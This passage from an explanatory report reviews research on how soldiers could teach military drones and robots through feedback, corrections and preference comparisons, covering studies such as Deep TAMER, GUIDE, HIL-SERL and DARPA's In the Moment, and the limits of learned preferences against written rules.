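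The 128 states in the UN-hosted Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss whether to start negotiating binding rules. A rule that let software finish an attack but not choose the target would be hard to enforce, because a drone that chooses its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that doesn't. Investigators could read the instructions on the Zaporizhzhia drone only because its makers hadn't encrypted them. Ukraine encrypts its own drone software so that Russia can't copy it, which would also make it harder for an outside investigator to find out whether a person had picked the target.

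## Whether operators can teach an agent in the time they have

A crew that discovers enemy decoys might have an hour to correct its drone, or only ten minutes. Experiments since 2017 suggest that one attentive person can teach a machine a narrow skill in a few minutes to a few hours. But in nearly all of these experiments, the trainer had a quiet room, a working link and no other tasks.

### Teaching by keeping score

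The least demanding way to teach an agent is to watch it and tell it "good" or "bad". In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, the agent learns to predict the score its trainer would give each possible action, and picks the action with the highest predicted score. If a drone is drifting left and the agent predicts 0.8 for tilting right, 0.1 for staying level and −0.6 for tilting left, the drone tilts right.

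Unlike an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, a TAMER agent considers only the predicted score for its next action, so the trainer has to look ahead for it. If a tilt will cause a crash in three seconds, she has to give it a low score now. The agent learns faster because it has less to work out, but it depends on her foresight.

The first version of TAMER used a simple linear formula to predict scores, which was no good for camera images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the formula with a neural network. Whenever the trainer gives a score h, the computer adjusts the network to reduce

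w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

where Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted score for action a in situation s, and w is the estimated probability that the trainer had that action in mind. If the network predicted 0.2 and she gave a 1, the computer moves the prediction towards 1, and it moves it further if w is large. (The original TAMER instead compared her score with a weighted total of the predictions for all the recent actions.)

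The weight is there because people take time to react. Warnell and colleagues assume that a score refers to something the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely. The window is 3.8 seconds long. The landing drone's agent acts 10.5 times a second, so if a trainer scored it this way, each press of the button would apply to

3.8 × 10.5 ≈ 40 actions

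with a weight of about 1/40 each.

Suppose the drone drifts for several seconds, then recovers sharply over half a second, and the trainer presses "good" half a second later. About five of the 40 actions were part of the recovery she liked, but the more than 30 that were part of the drifting she didn't like get the same praise.

With more presses, the errors tend to average out. If drifting comes before "good" about as often as before "bad", its predicted score settles near zero, while the recovery keeps its high score because it nearly always comes before "good". But the trainer may have to press the button many times to teach one simple point.

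A narrower window would help, but engineers would need to know how quickly people respond in that task. In a bowling game, trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins had fallen, so their feedback came two to four seconds after the throw. When Warnell and colleagues tried a weighting that favoured roughly the last second before the feedback, the agents did worse.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling

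That game was Atari Bowling, which was hard for reinforcement learning at the time. Nine people each played two games, practised scoring an agent for ten minutes, and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. They typically gave it on the order of 1,000 scores.

On average, the agents were outscoring their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester after 15. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that bowled better than they did. Reinforcement-learning programs had scored only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270, even after days of training. Agents taught by nine other people with the original TAMER learned nothing useful in that time.

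The result is still good evidence that people can recognise a performance they couldn't match themselves, which is useful if soldiers have to teach a drone to fly better than they can. The comparison with reinforcement learning is out of date, because the competing programs dated from 2015 and 2016.

The 15 minutes also leave out some preparation. Before the human training began, the researchers had used images from random play to train a network that compressed the game screen from 51,200 numbers to 100. Bowling is also a forgiving game for slow feedback, because little matters except where the player releases the ball and when it starts to spin, while a drone near the ground has to get many more actions right.

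### Twenty landings

The drone-landing experiment mostly avoids the delay problem because the trainer takes the joystick instead of pressing a button. The computer pairs each of her commands with the drone's sensor readings at that moment, so it doesn't have to infer what she was reacting to.

The four participants each taught the simulated drone in three ways: with demonstrations only, with interventions only, and with an equal mix of the two. They did this for 4, 8, 12 and 20 flights, starting each time with an agent that acted randomly. Goecks and colleagues then tested each agent on 100 landings.

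The combined method did best at 8, 12 and 20 flights. After eight flights it landed 74.75% of the time, against 54% for demonstrations alone. After 20 the gap had narrowed to 14 points (90.25% against 76.25%), and the combined method used 37.79% fewer samples of human control. A sample is one observation paired with one joystick command, and the combined method needed about 1,575 of them. If the computer recorded them at the agent's own rate of 10.5 a second, that is just two and a half minutes on the joystick, compared with about four minutes for demonstrations alone. (The participants had to watch the rest of the time as well.)

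The 14-point gap is uncertain. The standard errors were 5.63 and 2.72 points, so if the two results are treated as independent, the gap is a little over twice its own standard error. With only four participants, this is weak evidence at best. Each participant also used all three methods, so practice with one could have helped with another.

The task was also easier than a real landing. An engineer had written the software that found the landing pad in the camera image, so the agent didn't have to learn to do that, and its network was small enough to retrain while the drone was flying. The drone didn't face real weather either. Goecks and colleagues say a trainer might later have to correct for gusts and for differences between the simulated and real vehicle, and they call fitting the learning software onto a small drone's computer a critical hurdle.

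Later work added the final stage of the Cycle-of-Learning, in which the agent practices on its own. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports that the resulting agent learned faster than leading algorithms and needed less practice, but the drone was still simulated.

Testing may take longer than teaching. By the same arithmetic, a demonstration flight lasted about 12 seconds, so 20 demonstrations take four minutes and 100 test landings take 20 minutes. Showing that the crash rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 landings without a crash, or ten hours of flying. A simulator can run many landings at once, but somebody still has to fly the real drone to check the results.

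### Fifty people and a maze

Most studies of live feedback have had fewer than ten trainers, often including the people who designed the method. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2024), a project of Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory, recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithm or the tasks.

The trainers moved a mouse over a window, instead of pressing buttons, to show how well the agent was doing. This gave the computer a score on a continuous scale at every step, so it didn't need to spread one press over 40 actions. It matched each score to what the agent had been doing two seconds earlier in a bowling game and one second earlier in two maze games. The researchers fixed those delays after trying the tasks themselves, so the computer would match a slower trainer's scores to the wrong actions.

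The computer then added the person's score to the task's own reward:

r = r_human + r_task

In one maze, for example, the agent could see only the places it had explored, and had up to 15 seconds to find a treasure. It gained ten points for finding the treasure and lost one for every step. Without a trainer, an agent that explores at random rarely learns anything beyond the penalty for each step. A trainer can reward it for trying a new corridor. Because the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also considers future rewards, which a TAMER agent doesn't do.

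Each person gave scores for ten minutes, then a network trained on that person's scores took over for the next ten minutes. Pref-GUIDE builds on this arrangement.

In the maze games, the guided agents had a success rate up to 30% higher than the same algorithm without a person, and matched its performance in half the time. On average across all 50 trainers, the guided agents beat an updated version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points. In the bowling game, all the methods did about equally well.

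Zhang and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand, which gave the agent credit for exploring until the target came into view and then for getting closer. They treat this as an upper limit on what their trainers could achieve. So in these mazes, an engineer who understood the task could do without the trainers. The case for trainers is stronger in tasks where nobody can write such a reward, but these games can't test that.

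The participants also took six short cognitive tests, such as reacting to a colour change, predicting where a moving ball would go, and recognising rotated shapes. People who did well tended to train better agents, and the 15 highest scorers got the best results. Scores for rotating shapes and fitting them together were the strongest predictors overall, while quick reflexes were associated with success at hide-and-seek. The paper gives a p-value of 0.001 for the overall link, but the strength of the link is unclear because the printed correlation coefficient is greater than 1, which is impossible.

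If something similar holds for soldiers, an army can't assume that everyone who can operate a drone can also teach one. It could choose trainers by aptitude, as it chooses pilots, or look for methods that depend less on the trainer. Zhang and colleagues leave such methods for later work.

### A real robot that learns its settings

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *APPL*, tried demonstrations, interventions and scores on a real four-wheeled robot in obstacle courses. They kept the robot's existing navigation program and let it learn only the settings, such as its top speed and how far to stay from obstacles. The National Academies panel preferred this kind of limited learning.

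To learn from a demonstration, the software splits a person's drive into stretches, such as a narrow gap or an open floor. For each stretch, it searches for settings that would make the navigation program drive as the person did. The demonstration is short, because the robot crossed these courses in a minute or two. But the search took about eight hours on a laptop, and a crew would have to wait that long for the new settings.

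Interventions were quicker. One of the researchers followed the robot and corrected it four times, twice because it had got stuck and twice because it was driving badly or too slowly. The computer needed less than an hour for each correction. These are the average times the robot then took to finish the course, and to finish a new course with similar obstacles:

| What the robot learned from | Original course | New course |
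|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default settings) | 134 s | 109 s |
| The two corrections for getting stuck | 77 s | 71 s |
| All four corrections | 71 s | 59 s |
| All four corrections, plus demonstrations of the rest of the course | 78 s | 62 s |

The extra demonstrations in the last row made the robot slower. The person had driven more cautiously than the robot in places where it was already doing fine, and the robot copied her. So a trainer with little time should correct only the robot's mistakes.

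The robot also had to recognise when a lesson didn't apply. Xiao and colleagues tested this on 300 simulated courses. When the robot had learned only from the two corrections for getting stuck, and always used the settings from one of them, it was 31% slower than with its default settings. When it could return to the defaults in unfamiliar places, it did about as well as before the lesson. With all four corrections and the same ability to return to the defaults, it was significantly faster than with the defaults alone on 44% of the courses and significantly slower on 3%.

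Some people don't want to take over a moving robot, perhaps because they are afraid of crashing it. In *APPLE*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) let them score its driving instead. In one comparison, the robot took 143 seconds with default settings, 80 after learning from corrections and 75 after learning from scores. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant, but it is encouraging that the easier teaching method did no worse.

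The robot could also learn without this help. Xiao and colleagues trained it in simulation for six hours on 500 processors, with a handwritten reward for making progress, finishing quickly and avoiding obstacles. It then finished a real course in 34 seconds, compared with 73 seconds with default settings and 43 after a demonstration by a human who had again been too cautious.

This is a problem for anyone who wants soldiers to teach robots to drive fast, but speed is easy to put into a reward. If a platoon wants its robot to stay behind the ridge and keep off the gravel because of the noise, someone has to tell it to do that.

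The same project ran the whole Cycle-of-Learning on the real robot, though the teaching changed only the robot's settings. The robot started with what it had learned in simulation. In one place, a demonstration cut its time from 18.6 seconds to 12.5. In the next, corrections made no significant difference. In a third, scores cut its time from 89 seconds to 76. The researchers then used the simulator to train a single policy that drew on all these lessons. With that policy, the robot took 82 seconds in the third place, compared with 103 before any teaching, so it kept about four-fifths of the improvement. This is encouraging for an army that wants to collect lessons from several crews and send out one tested update.

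### Robot arms

The best-documented success on real machines is HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The system taught robot arms jobs such as pushing a memory card into a computer, fitting a car dashboard and flipping an object in a pan.

For each job, a person spends about five minutes operating the robot arm to collect examples of success and failure. A program learns from these to recognise when the job is done, and it then gives the arm a reward of one for success and zero for anything else. The person next gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the arm practises by itself while she watches, and she takes over with a special mouse when it gets stuck.

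The landing drone's agent copied its trainer's corrections, so it had no way to discover anything better. HIL-SERL instead uses a person's corrections as data for reinforcement learning. It draws half of each training batch from stored demonstrations and corrections, and half from stored records of the robot arm's own practice. Because the reward depends only on finishing the job, and is worth more the sooner it comes, the arm can learn to replace the person's clumsy movements with quicker ones.

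Nearly all the jobs took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the hardest, fitting a timing belt over pulleys, took six hours. The arms then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each job. Agents that only imitated people, in most cases with the same amount of human help, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average. They took 9.6 seconds per job, compared with 5.4 seconds for the others.

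On the harder jobs, most of the improvement came from live corrections. When the researchers gave the system 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard. With no human help, it never succeeded at any of the three jobs they tried.

A hundred successes in a row gives only 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. That might be acceptable in a factory, but an army would want a much lower failure rate for a machine that carries explosives.

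Training also takes considerable human effort. Someone has to watch throughout, though she intervenes less as the arm improves. Luo and colleagues found that short, specific corrections work best. If the trainer keeps taking over for long stretches and finishing the job herself, the computer overestimates how well things are going and training can become unstable. Most people would naturally finish the job, so soldiers would need to learn how to make these short corrections.

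Some jobs happen too fast for an operator to correct the agent partway through. Researchers taught a robot arm to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. A whip is slower than many weapons, but nobody can step in mid-stroke, so they gave the arm 30 demonstrations and let it practise.

The arms handled some disruptions well. They inserted the memory card while someone moved the computer, and tried again after someone forced their grippers open. The researchers show these cases on video but don't give success rates for them. Each policy also does only one job, in a workspace where the cameras already point at the right place.

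Newer methods keep much of this recipe. *ReF-HIL* (2026) tries to make better use of each human correction, but the arm still starts each of five jobs with 20 successful demonstrations, then practices while a person corrects it. Other researchers now use corrections to improve general-purpose robot models, which turn images and instructions into movements. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes this work for making the robot learn an entire job by reinforcement learning and for not explicitly dealing with changes in what the camera sees. Smoke, mud and dusk would cause such changes.

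### Correcting a crash before it happens

A trainer can score a mistake only after the agent makes it, and even her interventions often come late because she has to guess what the agent will do next. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) use software that shows her the path a simulated car will follow over the next second, and she takes over if the path ends in a crash.

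It also gets more out of each correction. Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked van and the trainer steers left. The agent learns that steering left is better than going straight at that moment, and assumes the same is true at the next few points on the path the car would otherwise have followed. It therefore learns what to do closer to the van without anyone driving there.

The assumption fails if the computer extends it too far, since steering left for long enough takes the car off the road. Cai and colleagues got the best results with four steps, or about 0.4 seconds of driving. Deep TAMER would apply one button press to the actions before it, over a period nearly ten times as long.

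With a real person teaching, the car completed 76% of its test drives after 12 minutes of training, compared with 95% for the human expert. The person was in control for 29% of the steps. The next best method completed 46% and needed the person for 49% of the steps. An agent trained only to copy 20,000 steps of human driving completed none.

The 12-minute figure comes from a simulator. The researchers also tested the method on simulated robot arms, but with trained programs in place of human teachers. They also assume that the trainer's corrections are always right, which may not hold for someone who has been awake for 20 hours.

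### What a crew would face

None of these experiments involved soldiers teaching a machine in the field, so the figures above are best read as what trainers can achieve when they are able to concentrate.

A crew with more vehicles than soldiers can't spare someone to supervise one robot's practice for an hour and a half, because that person wouldn't be watching the road or the other robots. Scoring by mouse is less work than driving, but the trainer still has to look at the screen.

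A poor link makes the delay problem worse. If the Ukrainian pilots' video lag of two or three seconds is added to Deep TAMER's window, a score could refer to anything from 2.2 to 7 seconds earlier, a span of about 50 of the landing drone's actions. Engineers could widen or shift the window if they measured the lag, but jamming can change the lag from one minute to the next. Interventions would suffer more, because the drone may already have crashed by the time the trainer sees the mistake.

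The experiments also let people start again. The simulated drone reappeared above its landing pad, and someone put the memory card back. When the ground robot made a mistake, the researcher stopped it, drove it back to where it had gone wrong, and showed it what to do. A soldier can do this at a training ground, but it would be dangerous under fire.

In these tests, nobody tried to trick or jam the agent, no commander changed the mission partway through, and no second trainer contradicted the first. Each trainer knew what she wanted the agent to do. Most of the computers were desktops or good laptops, which a ground vehicle could carry but a small drone couldn't.

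These experiments were almost entirely about teaching a machine how to move. Teaching a drone that a square roof means a decoy involves teaching it to identify what it is looking at, and success at landing or fitting dashboards is little evidence of how quickly a crew could do that. A crew might be able to teach the drone to keep its distance from square roofs, but only if the drone could already recognise one.

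A useful field trial would give the crew another job while it teaches the agent, interrupt the link, and change the task partway through. It would time the whole process, from when someone notices the problem to when the new policy passes its tests. It should also include a second group of crews who just report the problem and wait for engineers to send an update. If the update arrives first, there isn't much reason for crews to teach the agent.

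Time is less of a constraint if many machines can use the same lesson. An hour of teaching is a lot for one robot, but it works out to a minute each if engineers copy the result to 60. This favours having a few good trainers work at a base, with proper computers and time for tests. For a crew in the field, the evidence best supports small corrections to a robot's settings between missions. In 2021, the ground robot needed up to an hour of computing for each correction, and a faster computer should shorten that.

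## Whether human preferences are the right thing to learn, and whose

A crew with an hour to teach its drone can still teach it the wrong thing. Most of the teaching experiments avoided this problem because nobody disputes that a landing is good and a crash is bad. Military tasks are seldom so clear, and two experienced scouts can watch the same flight and disagree about whether it was careful or timid.

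### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a drone has flown two routes to a ridge and its operator prefers the first. Researchers usually turn such answers into a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each clip of behaviour has a score, and that the probability of a person preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

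If the scores are 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%.

A clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model assigns to each moment in it. The computer adjusts those rewards to make people's answers more probable. If the operator picks the clip to which the model gave a 73% chance, the computer changes the scores only a little. If she picks the other one, it changes them nearly three times as much, in the opposite direction. After a few hundred answers, the agent can practise using the model's rewards, without her.

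Comparisons are useful when a task is hard to demonstrate or to score. Nobody can fly ten drones at once with a joystick, but a soldier can watch two recordings of a ten-drone search and pick the better one. Scores out of ten are less dependable, because one sergeant may give a seven to a search that another would give a five.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed two kinds of feedback in a simulated driving task. Labelling a single moment as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.7 seconds on average, and comparing two clips took about seven seconds. But after 20 minutes of feedback, the agents that learned from comparisons drove considerably better than the one that learned from labels. The best of them needed 500 comparisons, which took a person about an hour.

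### What a comparison leaves out

When the operator picks A, she doesn't indicate how much better it is, so the size of the gap is estimated from how consistently people choose. Suppose soldiers choose the quicker of two routes 99 times in 100 because it saves five seconds, and also choose a route that avoids a crowd over one that doesn't 99 times in 100. In both cases, the model will score the preferred route about 4.6 points higher.

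Her answers also leave out her reasons. She may have preferred the left-hand route because it was in shadow, because it avoided noisy gravel, or because it kept the drone behind the ridge. The model will learn to favor whichever feature best fits her answers. If it learns to favor shadow when she cared about the ridge, it may later pick a shaded route with no ridge to hide the drone.

Hard limits are the most serious omission. Suppose a model has learned to give one point for each second saved and to deduct 20 for crossing the grounds of a hospital. A shortcut across the grounds that saves 25 seconds then scores five points more than going around, and the formula predicts that people would prefer it 99% of the time, though perhaps nobody ever compared those two clips. More comparisons could raise the penalty to 50 or 500 points, but a large enough saving would still outweigh it.

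In comparisons, people can also rank only the clips they are shown. If both clips show a bad attack, the agent learns which is less bad, but not that it should have called off the attack.

### When the person judging is on the team

The person giving preferences usually watches the agent from outside, but a soldier who works with a drone appears in the clips she compares. If they search a building slowly, she may prefer another clip even though she caused the delay, and the drone may then change something it was doing well. The drone's best action also depends on what she is about to do.

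Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, extended preference learning to teams of one person and one agent, where the reward depends on both partners' actions. They varied how many strategies the person was willing to follow and the share of training in which the agent could observe the person's real actions. In the easiest case, the person sticks to one plan and the agent sees it carried out throughout training. They treat this case as a rough upper limit on the team's performance.

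They tested three existing learning algorithms in two kinds of simulation. In one, the agent drove a car that had to overtake its partner's car and return to the same lane, and the partner had a preferred side for overtaking. In the other, the two partners shared a body. The human partner controlled a walking figure's right leg, for example, and the agent controlled its left.

The agents did best with a partner who had one visible plan. The team did worse when the partner switched at random among three plans, especially in a running task that neither could manage alone. Agents that could never see their partner's actions did much worse in every environment tested. If agents could see those actions only early in training, their performance dropped sharply as soon as the actions were hidden.

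No people took part in these learning experiments. One program played the human partner, and another generated the preferences from an existing reward. The results without access are close to a worst case, because the agent modeled its partner as acting at random. Even a crude model of what a soldier usually does would probably have helped.

In a separate study, 20 people made soup with a computer helper in a cooking game. In one version, they had to work out what the helper was doing and adapt to it. Six took the bowl the helper passed them, but only two of them finished the task. Ten ignored it and fetched their own bowl, and all ten finished. Bhambri and colleagues don't account for the other four. In the other version, participants followed a set plan, and all 20 finished. They took 46 seconds on average, compared with 93 when they had to adapt, and found the task somewhat less demanding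 and frustrating.

That result is awkward for the view that members of a good team keep adjusting to each other. But the game highlighted each step of the set plan in red, so it mostly showed that following instructions is easier than guessing a stranger's intentions. Soldiers already have drills for common situations, and an agent could learn its part in them. When the situation departs from the drill, the soldier will change her plan whether or not the agent has trained for it. Bhambri and colleagues also concede that an agent tuned to one partner may suit others badly, which matters in an army that rotates its people.

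Soldiers can also have preferences about the AI teammate itself, and these may not match how well the team performs. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play the cooperative card game Hanabi with AI partners. The team's final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how varied the AI's actions were and how well it worked with other AI players. Siu and colleagues hope to use such measures to train better partners. An army that did so would also have to keep measuring team performance, because it might otherwise train a mine-detecting drone that soldiers prefer but that finds fewer mines.

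### Whose answers count

A scouting drone could learn from its operator, her commander, a panel of experts or the law, and would learn something different from each. The operator might want it close by, to warn her of an ambush. Her commander might want it three kilometres ahead, watching a river crossing. A panel of veteran scouts, asked six months earlier, might choose somewhere in between. The law mainly limits what the drone may do to the people it finds, and has little bearing on where it scouts.

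The operator knows the terrain and what she can work with, but she has good reason to put her own safety first, which may be worse for nearby civilians. The commander has the authority to decide but usually isn't watching. A panel has time to argue, and engineers can test what it produces, but the panel can't know about decoys that first appeared this week.

The law applies regardless of what soldiers prefer. A model could correctly learn that 80% of soldiers would rather not fire on an ambulance without learning that the law protects ambulances.

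An army could rely on each source for a different subject. But the subjects overlap, so the agent would still have to learn from people who disagree. Madison and colleagues, the Army researchers who set out what command and control requires of machine learning, regard this problem as largely unsolved. Methods for combining many people's answers often assume that all the answers arrive in advance. Several handle only single decisions, not sequences, and some require everyone to answer every question. A headquarters staff can't meet these requirements, because its members come and go and each knows different things.

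Madison and colleagues want methods that can use different kinds of feedback from different people as events unfold, keep working when some of those people are unavailable, and account for their strengths and biases. Such methods would also have to determine when to learn from conflicting feedback and how to pass on critical information that only a minority holds.

Fitting one set of preferences to a group can hide minority views. Suppose ten staff officers compare two routes and seven prefer the northern one. A model that treats them as one person will fit a 70% preference for the northern route, which is a gap of 0.85 points between the routes' scores. It would fit the same gap if a single officer had chosen north seven times out of ten, so the result doesn't distinguish disagreement among officers from one officer's indecision.

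Suppose one of the three dissenters is a bridge specialist who knows that the northern bridge can't carry the vehicles. Madison and colleagues suggest that a system could weight feedback by expertise. Her answer would need to count more than five times as much as anyone else's to reverse the result. If that weight applied to every question, she would also have outsized influence on decisions about air defence, where she may know no more than anyone else.

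Even equally expert people can give answers that no set of scores fits. Suppose three officers rank the routes like this:

- North, centre, south
- Centre, south, north
- South, north, centre

Suppose three people compare three routes and, by two votes to one each time, prefer north to centre, centre to south, and south to north. The Bradley-Terry formula gives each route a single score, so its best fit to these votes scores all three equally, as it would if the voters had no preference. More data won't help in a case like this, so the commander should decide.

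### Matching one trusted person

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has explored an alternative to averaging in its In the Moment programme. It covers decisions on which experienced people disagree and nobody can prove who is right, such as which casualty to treat first in battlefield triage. Researchers describe a trusted decision-maker by a few attributes, such as a concern for fairness, and then look for an algorithm with a similar profile.

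Researchers can measure such attributes by giving people scenarios in which two considerations conflict. Suppose a medic is given ten scenarios in which she must choose between a badly wounded stranger and a less badly wounded comrade. If she treats the stranger first in eight of them, her profile on that attribute is 0.8. If an algorithm does so in only five, engineers can adjust it or pick a different one until the profiles are close.

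The hope is that people will delegate more to an algorithm that decides as they would, or as someone they trust would. A fair test would offer them both a matched and a mismatched algorithm without telling them which was which. Even if people delegated more to the matched algorithm, that wouldn't show it was better, because they may delegate to something that shares their mistakes. The test should also measure how the casualties would have fared, since they have the most at stake in whose profile the algorithm copies but don't get to choose it.

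### A dial for a network defender

Related research has tried changing an agent's priorities without retraining it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, worked with DARPA funding on software that defends a computer network. They published their code on GitHub under an account called ITM-Kitware, so the study appears to be an offshoot of In the Moment. (Kitware is the company they work for.)

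Network defenders usually have three aims: confidentiality (outsiders can't read the data), integrity (outsiders can't alter it), and availability (legitimate users can access it). These aims can conflict. For instance, restoring a hacked server from a clean copy removes the intruder but takes the server offline for a while.

Mujtaba and colleagues first trained an agent by reinforcement learning to protect a simulated network of 16 machines. It lost points when the attacker took over machines or disrupted operations, and also when it took a machine offline to restore it. The researchers deliberately left three servers out of this reward, so the trained agent ignored them. They then built a second policy that favoured whatever protected those servers, and mixed the two:

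new probability = (1 − α) × trained policy's probability + α × priority policy's probability

Suppose the agent can either restore the database server or defend something else. The trained policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the priority policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With an equal mix (α = 0.5), the probabilities become 0.55 and 0.45. An operator could adjust α during an attack without retraining either policy.

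The researchers also tried an adaptive version, which follows the trained policy until it detects that an attacker has hit one of the servers that matter, then follows the priority policy until the server is safe. For comparison, they retrained agents with a bonus for protecting those servers. These are the results with confidentiality as the priority, against an attacker who was looking for the three servers:

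| Defender | Steps that served the priority | Damage to the three servers | Original reward (best possible is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0% | 0.61 | −3,199 |
| Trained policy alone | 0% | 0.61 | −588 |
| Equal mix | 53% | 0.29 | −991 |
| Priority policy alone | 100% | 0.27 | −3,648 |
| Adaptive | 52% | 0.28 | −970 |
| Retrained with the larger bonus | 90% | 0.27 | −723 |

An equal mix halved the damage and moderately reduced the reward. Using only the priority policy barely reduced the damage further, and it left the rest of the network worse off than a defender that did nothing. The first column of figures, which Mujtaba and colleagues call the alignment score, measures how often the agent acted on the priority, not how much that helped.

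The adaptive version looks best when the attacker's interests are unknown. It scored −731 against an attacker who ignored the three servers, almost the same as the trained policy's −729. Its weakness is that it reacts only after an attacker has got in.

Retraining worked better on the small network, although each new priority needed a new agent. On larger networks it mostly stopped working. With 46 machines and availability as the priority, the retrained agent acted on the priority only 6% of the time. The adaptive agent cut the damage from 0.59 to 0.08, but its reward fell to −11,206, lower than the −8,343 it would have scored by only watching. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method preserves core performance, which is fair for some of their tests but not for this one.

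No operator expressed a preference in the study. The priority policy uses a formula to score actions by which servers they protect and what each server is worth. The damage measure also has built-in priorities, counting confidentiality three times as heavily as integrity or availability. An operator who cared most about integrity would see it improve only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.53, with an equal mix. So the study shows that an operator could steer a trained agent with a dial, but not that the dial's settings would match what she wants. Mujtaba and colleagues leave learning from human feedback for future work.

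The dial should appeal to people who want a supervised tool, since both policies stay fixed and testers can try many values of α in advance. They would need to test it because a mixture of two sensible policies isn't always sensible. If a drone is heading for a tree, and one policy favours passing on the left and the other on the right, an agent that picks between them at random ten times a second may hit the tree.

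### Adding reasons

One remedy for missing reasons is to ask people for them. Kazantzidis and colleagues did this with a simulated car that had to cover as much track as possible without driving onto the grass. They first trained a simulator on 600 recorded drives to predict what the camera would see next. A person then drove in this simulator for about five minutes, sometimes badly on purpose, which produced dangerous examples without damaging anything. The computer cut those drives into short clips and showed them in pairs.

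For each pair, the person first said whether each clip was safe. If only one was, the computer recorded a full-strength preference for it, labelled 1. If both were safe, the person could say which was better, and the computer recorded a label of 0.75. The computer then adjusted the Bradley-Terry probability towards the label. A label of 0.75 moves the two clips' scores towards a gap of 1.1 points, whereas a label of 1 keeps pushing them apart. Differences in safety therefore produce larger score gaps than differences in style, which partly makes up for the formula's lack of a measure of how strongly people feel.

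The extra questions added about half a second per comparison. In ten test drives, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on plain preferences, mainly because it slowed down for corners, but it also covered less track than the best of those cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues sensibly suggest plain preferences for a racetrack and justified ones for a city centre.

A second person also judged the same clips. Among the pairs that neither person skipped, the two disagreed on 2% of those with at least one unsafe clip and 23% of those in which both clips were safe. If this holds more widely, it suggests that operators could share one set of safety judgements while each chooses her own style. But "unsafe" here meant touching the grass, both people knew the rules well, and they skipped many of the hard cases. Soldiers would probably disagree far more about whether a man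 on a roof is a lookout.

Giving reasons for a preference does not make it a hard limit. Kazantzidis and colleagues offer a proof that their reward models prioritise safety, but it shows only that the safety answers influence training more strongly, and only if those answers are mostly right. In a version of the game with potholes, giving slightly more weight to avoiding grass than to avoiding potholes produced a car that almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Reversing the weights had the opposite effect. When the researchers added other cars and gave slightly less weight to avoiding crashes, the car hit more potholes as well, because collisions knocked it into them.

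A person can also give a reason out loud while correcting the machine. Suppose a driver nudges the steering wheel and her car moves away from both some traffic cones and a puddle. Software that learns only from the nudge will infer that she dislikes both. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the nudge with what she says. If she says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model marks cones as relevant, estimates how much more they should matter, and rates its own confidence. The software then changes the weight on cones and leaves the weight on puddles almost unchanged. If she just says "Stay away!", the confidence is lower and the software relies more on the nudge.

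In simulated driving and robot-arm tasks, this method cut the error in the learned reward by more than 70% compared with nudges alone or simpler ways of combining the two. People in the user studies found it easier to understand and preferred how it behaved. The method might suit a crew on a quiet road, but soldiers the Army surveyed expected voice commands to work badly in battle.

### What the moment of intervening gives away

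When people correct a robot, they provide comparisons between behaviours without being asked for them. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. The corrected movement is presumably better than what the robot was about to do. Wang also assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until she stepped in, so each moment before the intervention counts as better than the next. One correction therefore yields dozens of comparisons.

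Comparisons based on how people corrected the arm best identified where they wanted the object to go, while those based on when people stepped in best predicted later interventions, with an average error of about a second. Combining the two did well at both, including for people whose corrections the software had never seen. An alternative assumption, that behaviour first improves and then deteriorates, did worse.

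Wang hasn't yet used these preferences to train a robot. If such training works, a drone might detect that its operator is about to take over, and slow down or ask her why. But the assumption about timing holds only if the operator is attentive. If she steps in late because she was watching the road, the software will rank the drone's early mistakes above its later ones, and could fail to identify the early ones as mistakes.

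### Preferences or written limits

The obvious alternative for the hospital is a rule. Engineers can tell the agent to find the fastest route that stays outside the grounds, instead of deducting 20 points for crossing them. The rule forbids crossing however much time it would save. A lawyer or a commander can read the rule, testers can check it, and a separate component can enforce it while the drone flies (runtime assurance).

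Rules also handle time better. "Turn back if headquarters hasn't replied within 60 seconds" is easy to program with a timer. It is hard to teach by comparing pairs of clips that last a few seconds each, because they are too short to show the 60-second wait.

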